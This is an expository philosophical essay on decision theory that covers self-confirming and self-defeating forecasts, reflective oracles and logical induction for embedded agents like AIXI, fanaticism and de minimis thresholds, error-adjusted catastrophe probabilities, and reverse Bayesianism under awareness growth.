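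Let R(p) be the probability that an event happens if the agent's forecast of it is p. This *response function* is an expository device that appears in neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's. A forecast p is *consistent* if R(p) = p. An agent who knows R can settle only on a consistent forecast, because any other would give her a reason to change it. She can therefore consistently rule out an event, by giving it probability 0, only if R(0) = 0. Most events do not depend on the agent's forecast. For rain, R(p) might be 0.3 for every p, so 0.3 is the only consistent forecast.

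### Revolts and raids

Suppose a revolt of the titans needs both Oceanus and Iapetus, and each independently joins with probability p, Hyperion's announced forecast of a revolt. Then the probability of a revolt is R(p) = p². Suppose instead that Hyperion posts more guards the more he expects a raid, so that the probability of a raid is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p when his forecast of one is p. Finally, suppose Apollo can read Hyperion's mind and raids the palace exactly when Hyperion gives a raid a probability below 0.5.

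| Event | R(p) | Consistent forecasts | Can Hyperion exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | p² | 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Raid, with guards | 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.5 | No, because R(0) = 0.9 |
| Raid by a mind-reader | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None | No, because R(0) = 1 |

If Hyperion announces either that there will be no revolt or that one is certain, his forecast comes true, so both forecasts are *self-confirming*. Two Hyperions with the same evidence could therefore rule out opposite outcomes and both be right. The forecast of a revolt is less robust, because it sustains itself only if he is completely certain. If he starts at 0.99 and keeps replacing his forecast p with R(p), it falls below 0.0001 within ten rounds.

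In the guards example, ruling out a raid is *self-defeating* because it makes a raid 90% likely. Being certain of a raid is also self-defeating because it leaves a 10% chance of one. If Hyperion starts with a forecast of 0 and keeps revising it to match the probability it produces, he moves to 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and 0.295, and gradually approaches 0.5. Against the mind-reader, he never settles on a forecast. A raid is certain if his forecast is 0.49, but there will be no raid if it is 0.5.

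Even when R(0) = 0, excluding an event may be a bad idea. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent who is certain that she won't take the $10 takes the $5 instead. Her belief is correct, but she ends up with $5 less than she could have had.

### Publishing a forecast that comes true

The method comes from two papers on public predictions. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of a price if buyers and sellers would react to it. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), asked the same about elections. Some voters may switch to the candidate who is ahead in the polls, and others to the one who is behind.

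Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if the polls showed a tie, and would lose 0.4 points for every point by which her published share exceeds 50%. A pollster who publishes 52% will be wrong, because she will get 51.2%. He will be right if he publishes 51.43%.

Such a number exists whenever the reaction is *continuous*, which means that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. The difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because R(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when p = 1, because R(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some p, and there R(p) = p. Simon cited the general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. It implies that any continuous function from a solid ball to itself maps at least one point to itself.

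The theorem is more useful to a pollster than to an austere agent. The pollster wants any forecast that will come true, but the theorem doesn't imply that there is only one, or that 0 is among them. It also doesn't apply to the mind-reading Apollo, because the probability of his raid jumps from 1 to 0. If Apollo misread Hyperion's mind slightly, so that the chance of a raid fell steeply but continuously from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, Hyperion would have a consistent forecast between those two values of p.

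### Tomorrow's beliefs

Richness requires an agent's model to contain propositions about her own beliefs, and most of these cause no trouble. Herrmann's example is the principle of *reflection*, which requires an agent to defer to her future opinions. In the version he takes from a 2013 paper by Huttegger, if she gives positive probability to her future probability for A being r, then her current probability for A, conditional on that, should equal r.

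Suppose Hyperion will see Phoebe tomorrow. He thinks there is a 60% chance that he will then be 90% sure that Apollo is stronger, and a 40% chance that he will be 40% sure. By reflection, his probability today that Apollo is stronger should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. His model must include the proposition "tomorrow Hyperion will be 90% sure", which the Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows. The proviso about positive probability also fits austerity, because Hyperion never has to defer to an opinion he is certain he will not have. This case causes no problem because Apollo's strength doesn't depend on what Hyperion thinks of it.

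Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a sentence for which an agent would be mistaken to defer to her later probability. The sentence is true exactly when that probability is below some number, such as 0.5. If she learns that she will later give it 0.6, reflection requires her to give it 0.6 now, yet she can see that it is false. Her later self may be reasonable, but her present self knows what probability her later self will give, and that determines whether the sentence is true.

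### A lamp that lights when she doubts it

The difficulty is worse if the sentence is about the agent's present beliefs. Suppose a scanner reads her mind and turns on a lamp if and only if her probability for A, "the lamp is on", is below 0.5. She obeys the laws of probability, knows how the scanner works, and always knows her own probabilities. If her probability for A is below 0.5, she knows that it is, so she should be certain that the lamp is on. If it is 0.5 or more, she should be certain that the lamp is off. Either way she has the wrong probability. Ruling out A doesn't help, because that would turn on the lamp.

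Philosophers usually discuss a sentence that refers to its own probability, a relative of "this sentence is false". One could object that a proposition is a set of worlds and that no set of worlds corresponds to such a sentence. That objection is harder to make when the forecast is about whether a lamp will be on, even if the lamp responds to the forecast, because there is a set of worlds in which the lamp is on.

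Michael Caie, in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), argues from examples like this that rational agents must sometimes break the laws of probability. Part of his argument concerns accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy gives each true proposition the value 1 and each false one the value 0, and adds up the squared distances between these values and the agent's probabilities. In the example:

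| Probability for A | Probability for not-A | The lamp | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | On | 0.5202 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Off | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Off | 0.25 |

The laws of probability require the first two columns to add up to 1. The middle row is the best an agent can do within these laws, but she does better by becoming certain that the lamp is off while remaining 50% confident that it is on.

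Betting arguments don't support the laws here either. A bookmaker who knows the agent's probability for A can make her lose money whatever that probability is. If it is 0.5 or more, he sells her a bet on A at that price, the lamp is off, and she loses what she paid. If it is below 0.5, he buys the bet from her, the lamp is on, and she has to pay out more than she received.

Caie's test has an agent compare the probabilities she could adopt, taking into account how each would affect the facts. In a 2015 reply, Catrin Campbell-Moore objects that the test can also require an agent to be wrong about her own probabilities, or to be less than certain of a simple logical truth, and that its results can depend on how one measures inaccuracy.

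The usual accuracy argument for the laws of probability holds the facts fixed. By that test, probabilities of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for not-A are better than Caie's 0.5 and 1, because their inaccuracy is lower whether the lamp is off (0.125 instead of 0.25) or on (1.125 instead of 1.25). But an agent who adopts these probabilities turns on the lamp, and then wishes she had given A a higher probability. So the usual argument doesn't determine which probabilities she should settle on.

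The easiest assumption to give up seems to be that she knows her own probabilities exactly. If she could not tell whether her probability for A was just above or just below 0.5, she could reasonably be unsure about the lamp. This is consistent with richness, which requires her to have beliefs about her beliefs but allows those beliefs to be uncertain.

### Being right for the wrong reasons

Hilary Greaves, in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), discusses less extreme cases, in which an agent's belief affects only the chance of an event. Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss dislikes confidence and she cannot hide hers. If her probability for being promoted is p, her chance is 1 − p, so she should settle on 0.5.

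Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. Here R(p) = p, so every forecast is consistent. Whether he rules out success or failure, he will be right. His expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is zero at both extremes and largest at 0.5. Being certain of either outcome therefore minimizes his expected error, and accuracy gives him no reason to choose one over the other. He would obviously prefer to be certain of success. That preference is a reason to want the belief, but most philosophers would not count it as evidence that he will succeed.

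Emily's case is the hardest. She can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where q is her probability that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the other ten has a probability of 1/2 of coming out. The best she can do is assign 1/2 to each, which gives an expected inaccuracy of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her total inaccuracy is then 1, all of it from her false belief about the child in front of her.

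It seems absurd to call Emily rational for denying what she can see. Greaves finds that a version of causal decision theory, applied to the choice of beliefs, gives sensible verdicts in most of her examples, but that no theory of this type does so for cases like Emily's. An austere agent therefore needs a better reason to exclude a proposition than that doing so would make her more accurate overall. In Emily's case, excluding the proposition would not even make it false, as it would in Bob's.

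### Seven mornings and two envelopes

The reader who asked Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein what an agent can "meaningfully consider" gave an example in which an agent's forecast affects the outcome through her choices. On each of seven mornings, she wakes in a room with two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and picks one. She then forgets what happened. On the first morning, the money is placed at random. On every later morning, it is in the envelope she did not pick the day before. She knows these rules but never knows which day it is, and she has no way of choosing at random.

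If she thinks each envelope is equally likely to contain the money, she might pick envelope 1 every morning and expect to win $350, but she can win only on the first morning, so she wins $50 on average. If she instead concludes that the money is probably in envelope 2, she will pick envelope 2 every morning, and then the money will usually be in envelope 1.

Let p be her probability that the money is in envelope 1 today, and let R(p) be the average share of mornings on which it is. If p is above 0.5, she always picks envelope 1, and R(p) = 1/14. If p is below 0.5, she always picks envelope 2, and R(p) = 13/14. If p is exactly 0.5, then without memory or chance she breaks the tie the same way every morning, so R(0.5) is also 1/14 or 13/14. No forecast is therefore consistent. Hyperion has the same problem with the mind-reader, but here she herself, on the previous day, takes the mind-reader's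 place.

The reader blamed the word "today", which refers to different days on different mornings. The reply was that she might well give each envelope a probability of one half, but that some cases of this kind may have no fixed point, which might be a reason to model beliefs differently.

Their suggestion of one half is more defensible than the reader allowed, though it depends on his ban on chance. If she could toss a coin each morning, the money would be in each envelope half the time, one half would be consistent, and she really would win $350 on average. If she knew the date, she could do even better by picking envelope 1 on odd days and envelope 2 on even days, and she would win every time after the first morning. The word "today" matters because she doesn't know the date and so can't do this. But replacing "today" with specific days would not give her a consistent forecast, since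 an agent who is sure that she always picks envelope 1 can work out that the money is in envelope 2 on day four.

### AIXI cannot fit inside its own hypotheses

A rich model has to include the agent doing the modelling. But AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, so it leaves out the world that contains it.

A computable version cannot fix this, because no program can learn to predict every computable world, even if each world is just a sequence of zeros and ones. For any program that tries, a second program can run it and always output the digit to which the first assigns the lower probability. The second program's output is a computable sequence that the first never learns to predict. Adding worlds that contain AIXI to the list of hypotheses doesn't help either, because the ideal learner for the longer list is even harder to compute and is missing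 from that list for the same reason.

Herrmann calls AIXI "only semi-computable", which means roughly that a program could approach the right values from one side. Choosing exactly the actions AIXI would choose may be considerably harder, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

The same paper examines the most direct repair, called *joint AIXI*. The agent uses universal probabilities to predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Since its actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, the paper considers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. It proves that joint AIXI can then fail to learn a trivial world, in which each observation repeats the action before it. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves this for worlds that don't involve chance. The failure may never arise in practice, because nobody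 has shown that joint AIXI would choose the actions that cause it.

### An oracle that answers at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way for an ideal reasoner to belong to the class of things it reasons about. Their method uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query. A program can query it about whether the probability that some program M outputs 1 is greater than p, and M may query the same oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return yes or no at random.

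Random answers let a reflective oracle handle programs that do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would always answer yes, and M would always output 0. If it were smaller, the oracle would always answer no, and M would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that every reflective oracle must answer this question yes or no with equal probability. Randomizing provides the intermediate probabilities that were missing when Apollo could read Hyperion's mind. The general proof that reflective oracles exist is also a fixed-point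 argument.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply this to Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if they match, and the second wins if they differ. If both were ordinary programs, neither could predict the other perfectly. If they could, the second would show the opposite of whatever the first was going to show, and the first would foresee this and switch. If each tried to run the other's program, neither would ever finish. With a reflective oracle, each can reason about the other as part of the world, and each shows heads half the time. In general, such agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each does the best it can given what the others do.

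*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses the oracle to repair AIXI. The agent now considers every world that a program with access to the oracle could produce. It can compute its average over these worlds with the same oracle, so they can include worlds that contain such an agent. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to many agents who are learning about each other. A *grain of truth* is a positive probability for what the other players will really do. A player who starts by excluding the others' true strategies may never discover them, however long she plays.

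The oracle does not exist, and no computer could replace it exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program could approximate one as closely as you like, but could never determine how close it had come. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* considers the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach but its unlimited computation a serious limitation, partly because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

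A less obvious drawback appears when several forecasts are consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that leads the players to choose it. When each titan will revolt only if the others do, they may all revolt or all stay home, depending on the oracle. Their beliefs will be correct in both cases, but only because they all consult the same oracle, and the theory doesn't explain why they have that one.

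### A market in sentences

*Logical induction* uses an ordinary program instead of an oracle. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the program's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. The program updates its prices as it proves more theorems. It is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits at these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such programs exist.

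*Logical Induction* (2016) explains more fully how the market handles the lamp. For each day n, the market prices the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. The rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so buying and selling balance at some price, which approaches 80 cents as n grows. Anyone with enough computing power can check afterwards whether a given day's price was below 80 cents. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no fast strategy can reliably tell in advance, and "below" looks about 80% likely.

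The inductor has good beliefs about itself because it doesn't know its own prices exactly. It learns to recognise when a price lies in a given range, with an error that shrinks over time, but it can still be unsure about a price at the edge of the range. It also defers to its future opinions only approximately, because exact reflection would make it accept the sentence about its later probability even after learning that the sentence was false.

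In the limit, a logical inductor gives a positive probability to every sentence that its axioms do not refute, even if the sentence is false. This amounts to regularity for mathematics.

The program's probabilities fully obey the laws of probability only in the limit. On any particular day they may break those laws, because the program hasn't yet had time to work out all the connections between sentences. Caie thought a rational agent's probabilities might break them too, but for a different reason. Garrabrant and colleagues list other drawbacks. The program uses its resources inefficiently, and most of its guarantees concern the long run, with little indication of how long that is. It also has no way of making decisions and may give poor estimates of what would follow from something impossible, so it offers little help to someone who has to evaluate an act she has ruled out.

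### Predicting oneself along with everyone else

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) returns to AIXI and makes decisions part of the theory. Its agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes the agent and everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it has to be able to learn about itself. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, so its theory also has the drawbacks of those oracles.

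Because each hypothesis covers both the agent and its surroundings, the agent's own actions are evidence about what others will do. Simpler universes start with higher probabilities, and two similar agents take a shorter program to describe than two unrelated ones, so the agent expects others to resemble it to some extent before it has met them. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it therefore cooperates, which Meulemans and colleagues regard as an advantage. Causal decision theorists would disagree, so adopting this theory of self-prediction also means taking a side in that dispute.

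Such agents provably end up close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Some of these beliefs may be false. The agent's predictions become accurate about the history that unfolds, but that history may contain no test of what would have followed from an act the agent never performs. For example, an agent that believes defecting would make everyone else defect forever may never defect. It then never finds out whether the belief was true, and nothing it observes gives it a reason to stop predicting that it will cooperate.

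## Rare events and technologies not yet invented

Hyperion has no plan for a flood. He may be certain that no flood can reach a palace in the sky. He may think that one could but is too unlikely to plan for. Or he may never have thought of floods. He behaves the same way in all three cases until water comes under the door.

Austerity requires an agent's model to leave out a flood only if he is certain that it cannot happen. If he considers a flood negligible, he gives it a small positive probability and ignores it for convenience. If he has never thought of floods, he has not ruled them out, because he has no proposition about them to rule out.

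If he is certain that there will be no flood, he will also pay up to a dollar for a bet that pays a dollar if the palace stays dry. If he has never thought of floods, neither that bet nor the opposite one means anything to him. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, reports that Burkhard Schipper uses the second pattern to detect unawareness, counting an agent as unaware of an event if she treats both the event and its negation as null. A theorist can't test for this by offering her bets on the event, since the offer would make her think of it.

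### Evidence cannot raise a zero

Suppose Hyperion gives a flood probability zero, and then finds water in the hall. Let A be the flood and B the water, and suppose that B had a positive probability. "A and B" cannot be more probable than A, so

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 0 / P(B) = 0.

He has to conclude that someone left a tap running. If he then finds fish in the hall, he needs another explanation for them. Taking conditional probabilities as basic doesn't help him, because all the major accounts keep the rule P(A | B) · P(B) = P(A and B), as Easwaran notes. He could change his mind only by learning something that had probability zero.

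A tiny positive probability can grow quickly. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a flood, and that water in the hall is a thousand times as likely with a flood as without one. Finding water there raises the odds of a flood to about one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength makes the odds about even. So if he wants to ignore a negligible event, he should leave it out of today's calculation but keep its probability in his beliefs.

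### What it costs to leave an event out

The cost of leaving out an event has a simple upper limit if utilities are bounded and the agent's acts do not affect the event. Choose the scale so that the worst possible consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Let E be an event of probability e. The expected utility of an act f is then

U(f) = (1 − e) · U(f | not E) + e · U(f | E).

An agent who leaves out E uses U(f | not E) instead. The difference between the two values is

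e · [U(f | E) − U(f | not E)].

Both terms in the brackets lie between 0 and 1, so the act's value changes by at most e. Leaving out E might raise the value of one act and lower that of another, so the difference between two acts' values changes by at most 2e.

The loss from a mistaken choice is smaller than this. Suppose she chooses g over f because g is at least as good when she ignores E. Then g can have lower expected utility than f only because of what happens in E, which contributes at most e to the difference. If e is one in a thousand, ignoring E can lower her expected utility by at most a thousandth of the difference in utility between the best and worst consequences.

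In Hyperion's original decision table, the error in the value of a single act reaches its limit. His utilities range over 200,000 units, and he has a 3% chance of being stronger than Apollo. Ignoring that chance lowers the value of fighting from −94,000 to −100,000, which is exactly 3% of the range. He flees in either case, so the mistake does not reduce his expected utility.

The limit applies to the total probability of everything the agent leaves out. If she ignores a thousand mutually exclusive events, each with a probability of one in two thousand, she has ignored events with a total probability of one half. The limit is also relative to the range of her utilities. If that range runs from the extinction of humanity to a million years of happiness for everyone, a millionth of it may be more than the utility at stake in any other decision she makes.

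Savage's postulates imply bounded utilities, so his agent always has this guarantee for some choice of scale. The guarantee fails if utilities are unbounded, because however small e is, there could be a consequence worth 1,000/e, and giving it probability e adds 1,000 to the value of an act. It therefore also fails in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory if desirabilities are required to be unbounded, which is one way to make probabilities unique in that theory.

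### An event that depends on one's own choice

The guarantee also fails if the probability of the event depends on what the agent does. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to fund a project that could lead to a *transformative technology*, one whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fund the project. It gives the technology a probability of 30% if it does and 0.01% if it does not. The technology's overall probability is therefore

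0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0031, or 0.31%.

This may matter even though it looks small. Suppose the technology is worth 1, a failed project 0, and keeping the money without the technology 0.1.

| | Value with the technology in the model | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the project | 0.3 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 0.1001 | 0.1 |

Leaving out an event with a probability of 0.31% lowers the value of funding by 30% of what is at stake. It also reverses the decision, causing a loss of about 0.2, or about 65 times the probability of the event.

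The probability that matters for the value of an act is the probability of the event given that act. Since "T and A" cannot be more probable than T,

P(T | A) ≤ P(T) / P(A).

If the laboratory were certain to fund the project, the limit would be P(T), as before. With a 1% chance of funding, the limit is a hundred times higher, at 31%. The less likely an agent thinks she is to perform an act, the less she can infer from an event's low overall probability about whether the act would lead to it. She should therefore check an event's probability given each of her options before leaving it out.

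This mistake cannot happen if she is certain that the technology is impossible. If P(T) = 0 and there is some chance that she will fund the project, then P(T | fund) = 0 too, so she already thinks the project would fail. The mistake comes from rounding a small probability down to zero, which assigns her a belief about the project that she never held.

Someone using Savage's theory would probably avoid the mistake too. The states in his table must not depend on what he does, so he would choose a state such as "the project would succeed if funded", which has a probability of about 30% and is hard to overlook. Spohn could also cite the example in support of his ban on act probabilities, which would leave the laboratory with only the 30% and the 0.01%, and it would have to look at both.

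The laboratory is unlikely to discover its error. Because it has ruled out the technology, it keeps its money, and the technology then has a 0.01% chance of arriving. This means that R(0) = 0.0001 in the response function, so a forecast of zero is nearly self-confirming, and the laboratory's forecasts will look accurate after a few decades without the technology.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities on purpose

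Some philosophers think a rational agent may ignore sufficiently small probabilities even if the stakes are enormous. They are mainly concerned with *tail events*, which are very improbable but have large consequences. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes the problem that worries them, called *fanaticism*. A fanatical theory implies that it is better to give up any guaranteed good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough, even though you will almost certainly get nothing.

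Expected utility theory is fanatical if utilities are unbounded. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an immense reward tomorrow. You are almost certain he is lying, but if he promises enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who follow the theory in such cases, or pay ever higher prices to play the St Petersburg game, will very probably end up poor for no good reason. He concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, regardless of the utilities. He calls this "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, proposed it in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg game. The naturalist Buffon later suggested a threshold of one in ten thousand, which he took to be the chance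 that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day.

Nicholas Smith defended a similar principle in 2014 by appealing to precision. An engineer only has to make a part to within some tolerance of the specified length. Smith thinks practical decisions also have tolerances. For any decision, there is some threshold such that an agent can ignore outcomes with probabilities below it without being irrational. The threshold can differ between decisions, so his principle does not by itself imply that one in ten thousand is always negligible.

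The problem with these proposals is that what you can ignore depends on how finely you divide up the outcomes. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and each ticket wins a different prize. If you ignore every outcome with a probability of one in a million, you ignore the whole lottery. Or suppose a machine has an even chance of killing you, but could do so in a billion slightly different ways, all equally likely. Each has a probability of one in two billion, so you could ignore them all and switch on the machine for a penny. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs argued that Smith's principle permits arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards, unless Smith gives up ordinary dominance reasoning.

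A defender can rank the outcomes from worst to best and cut a fixed total probability from each end. Dividing the deaths more finely then makes no difference, because the rule counts their combined probability. But the rule also gives less weight to risks above the threshold. Suppose it cuts 1% from each end, and the worst outcome is a disaster with a probability of 1.01%. The agent then treats the disaster as if its probability were about 0.01%. If its probability were 1%, the agent would give up nothing to prevent it, however terrible it was.

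Regulators use rules like this under the name *de minimis*, meaning that some risks are too small to bother with. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of a person, or is useless to anyone with ordinary limits on information and thought. Suppose a factory's waste will kill exactly one of ten million people, chosen at random. Each person's risk of dying from it is one in ten million. If that is below the threshold, applying the rule to each person separately means ignoring every one of these risks, although someone is certain to die. Applying the rule to the total instead requires first adding up all the risks, including those the rule was supposed to let people ignore.

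The same problem arises for one person over time. The chance of a fatal crash on any single drive may be below one in a million, but a person who drives every day for fifty years makes over 18,000 trips. Wearing a seatbelt makes sense because of the overall risk. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this explanation but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. That seems right, since the mugger's offer comes only once and so doesn't add up over time as the driver's risks do.

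In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) further objects that excluding a state changes the expected value of every act to which the state is relevant, including acts that have nothing to do with the reason for excluding it. An agent who gives the state probability zero will refuse any bet on it, however generous. If she ignores the chance of a house fire so that she doesn't have to worry about candles, she should also cancel her fire insurance. She could avoid this by ignoring the fire only when she thinks about candles, but then she no longer uses the same probabilities for all her decisions.

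A Jeffrey–Bolker agent's preferences can fit several probabilities for the same disaster, so it may not be clear which events fall below the threshold. If the threshold is one in a thousand, she could be ignoring the disaster under one representation of her preferences and taking it into account under another.

Terje Aven and Seif defended the *de minimis* principle as useful in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them and discuss the idea that a low probability is negligible only if the knowledge behind it is good enough. This requirement is reasonable, since a probability of one in a billion is reassuring only if the reasoning that produced it is sound.

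### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it would be naive to adopt this number, because the report may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates only P(X | A), whereas the reader wants

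P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is the product of these, one in a million. The reader's probability should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

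Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never need to be retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in theory, in the model and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory of physics did not include radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model ignored what one form of lithium would do in the explosion. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through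 an error in calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

Fears about particle accelerators show that even a small chance of error in an argument can matter. One safety analysis put the probability that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis takes about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, because no observers would have remained. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it also depends on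 a complex model.

A second independent argument helps because the chance that both are flawed is lower than the chance that either one is. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail: such black holes would decay, stable ones would probably not lose their electric charge, and if they did, old stars would already have shown the damage.

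Ord and colleagues argue that giving this much weight to argument errors doesn't make every action unsafe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, so keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply their method to their own paper and conclude that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and one should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

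The weak point in Ord and colleagues' formula is P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails. They admit it is the hardest number to estimate, and their formula shows this uncertainty without removing it. An agent who has no idea what the probability is can make the result almost as large or as small as she likes.

A report's argument that a catastrophe is impossible establishes at most that P(X | A) = 0. By the formula, P(X) itself is zero only if the reader is certain either that the argument is sound or that the catastrophe would not happen even if the argument failed. Hyperion's confidence that no flood can reach him depends on an argument about the height of his palace. If he admits any chance that he has the height wrong and that a flood would then reach him, an austere model has to include the flood.

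### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Kelvin could not have included radioactivity in his model. Karl Popper generalized this point in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge affects it and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover. Anyone who could work out a discovery in full today would already have made it. Popper thought this was true of any predictor, human or mechanical, that tries to forecast its own future results.

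The argument is strong against forecasts of what a discovery will contain, but much weaker against forecasts that one will happen. In 1895, an engineer who had no idea how to build an aeroplane could still give a probability to "somebody will make a powered flight within twenty years", because this describes the machine by what it would do. Most forecasts of transformative technology describe it in the same way, so an agent's model can include such a technology long before anyone knows how to make it.

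Some possibilities are harder to describe in advance. Dietrich calls an agent *radically* unaware of something if she cannot imagine or represent it at all, such as a flavour unlike any she has tasted. Her unawareness is not radical if she could consider the possibility but doesn't, perhaps because she overlooked it or decided that thinking about it is not worth the effort. Hyperion's unawareness of floods is probably not radical, because a single question could remove it.

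### Making room for a new possibility

*Awareness growth* happens when an agent comes to consider possibilities that were absent from her model. She can't learn about them by conditioning, since they had no probability before. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when the agent adds a new one.

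In Dietrich's example, a planner is deciding where to build a nuclear power plant on an island and has not thought of tsunamis. Suppose he starts with three mutually exclusive possibilities and then gives a tsunami a 2% chance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging earthquake | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Damaging storm | 0.30 | 0.294 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.588 |
| Tsunami | not in the model | 0.02 |

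The storm is still three times as likely as the earthquake. The rule is named for undoing ordinary conditioning. If the planner later learned there would be no tsunami, he would return to the numbers in the first column.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences, in a framework that includes lotteries with known probabilities. Dietrich derives a similar one from six axioms in the style of Savage, without assuming any such lotteries. His agent can discover new consequences as well as new states, and can also start to distinguish possibilities that he used to lump together. The theorem has three rules:

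- Utilities of consequences that the discovery does not affect can change only in their zero point and unit. If storm damage was halfway between no damage and total loss, it stays halfway.
- Probabilities of events that the discovery does not affect all change in the same proportion.
- Enough events, such as the tosses of a fair coin, keep exactly the same probabilities throughout.

If awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

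None of these rules determines what probability the planner should give a tsunami, which is the number that matters most for the decision about the power plant. He could give it 2% or 50% and keep the old ratios in either case.

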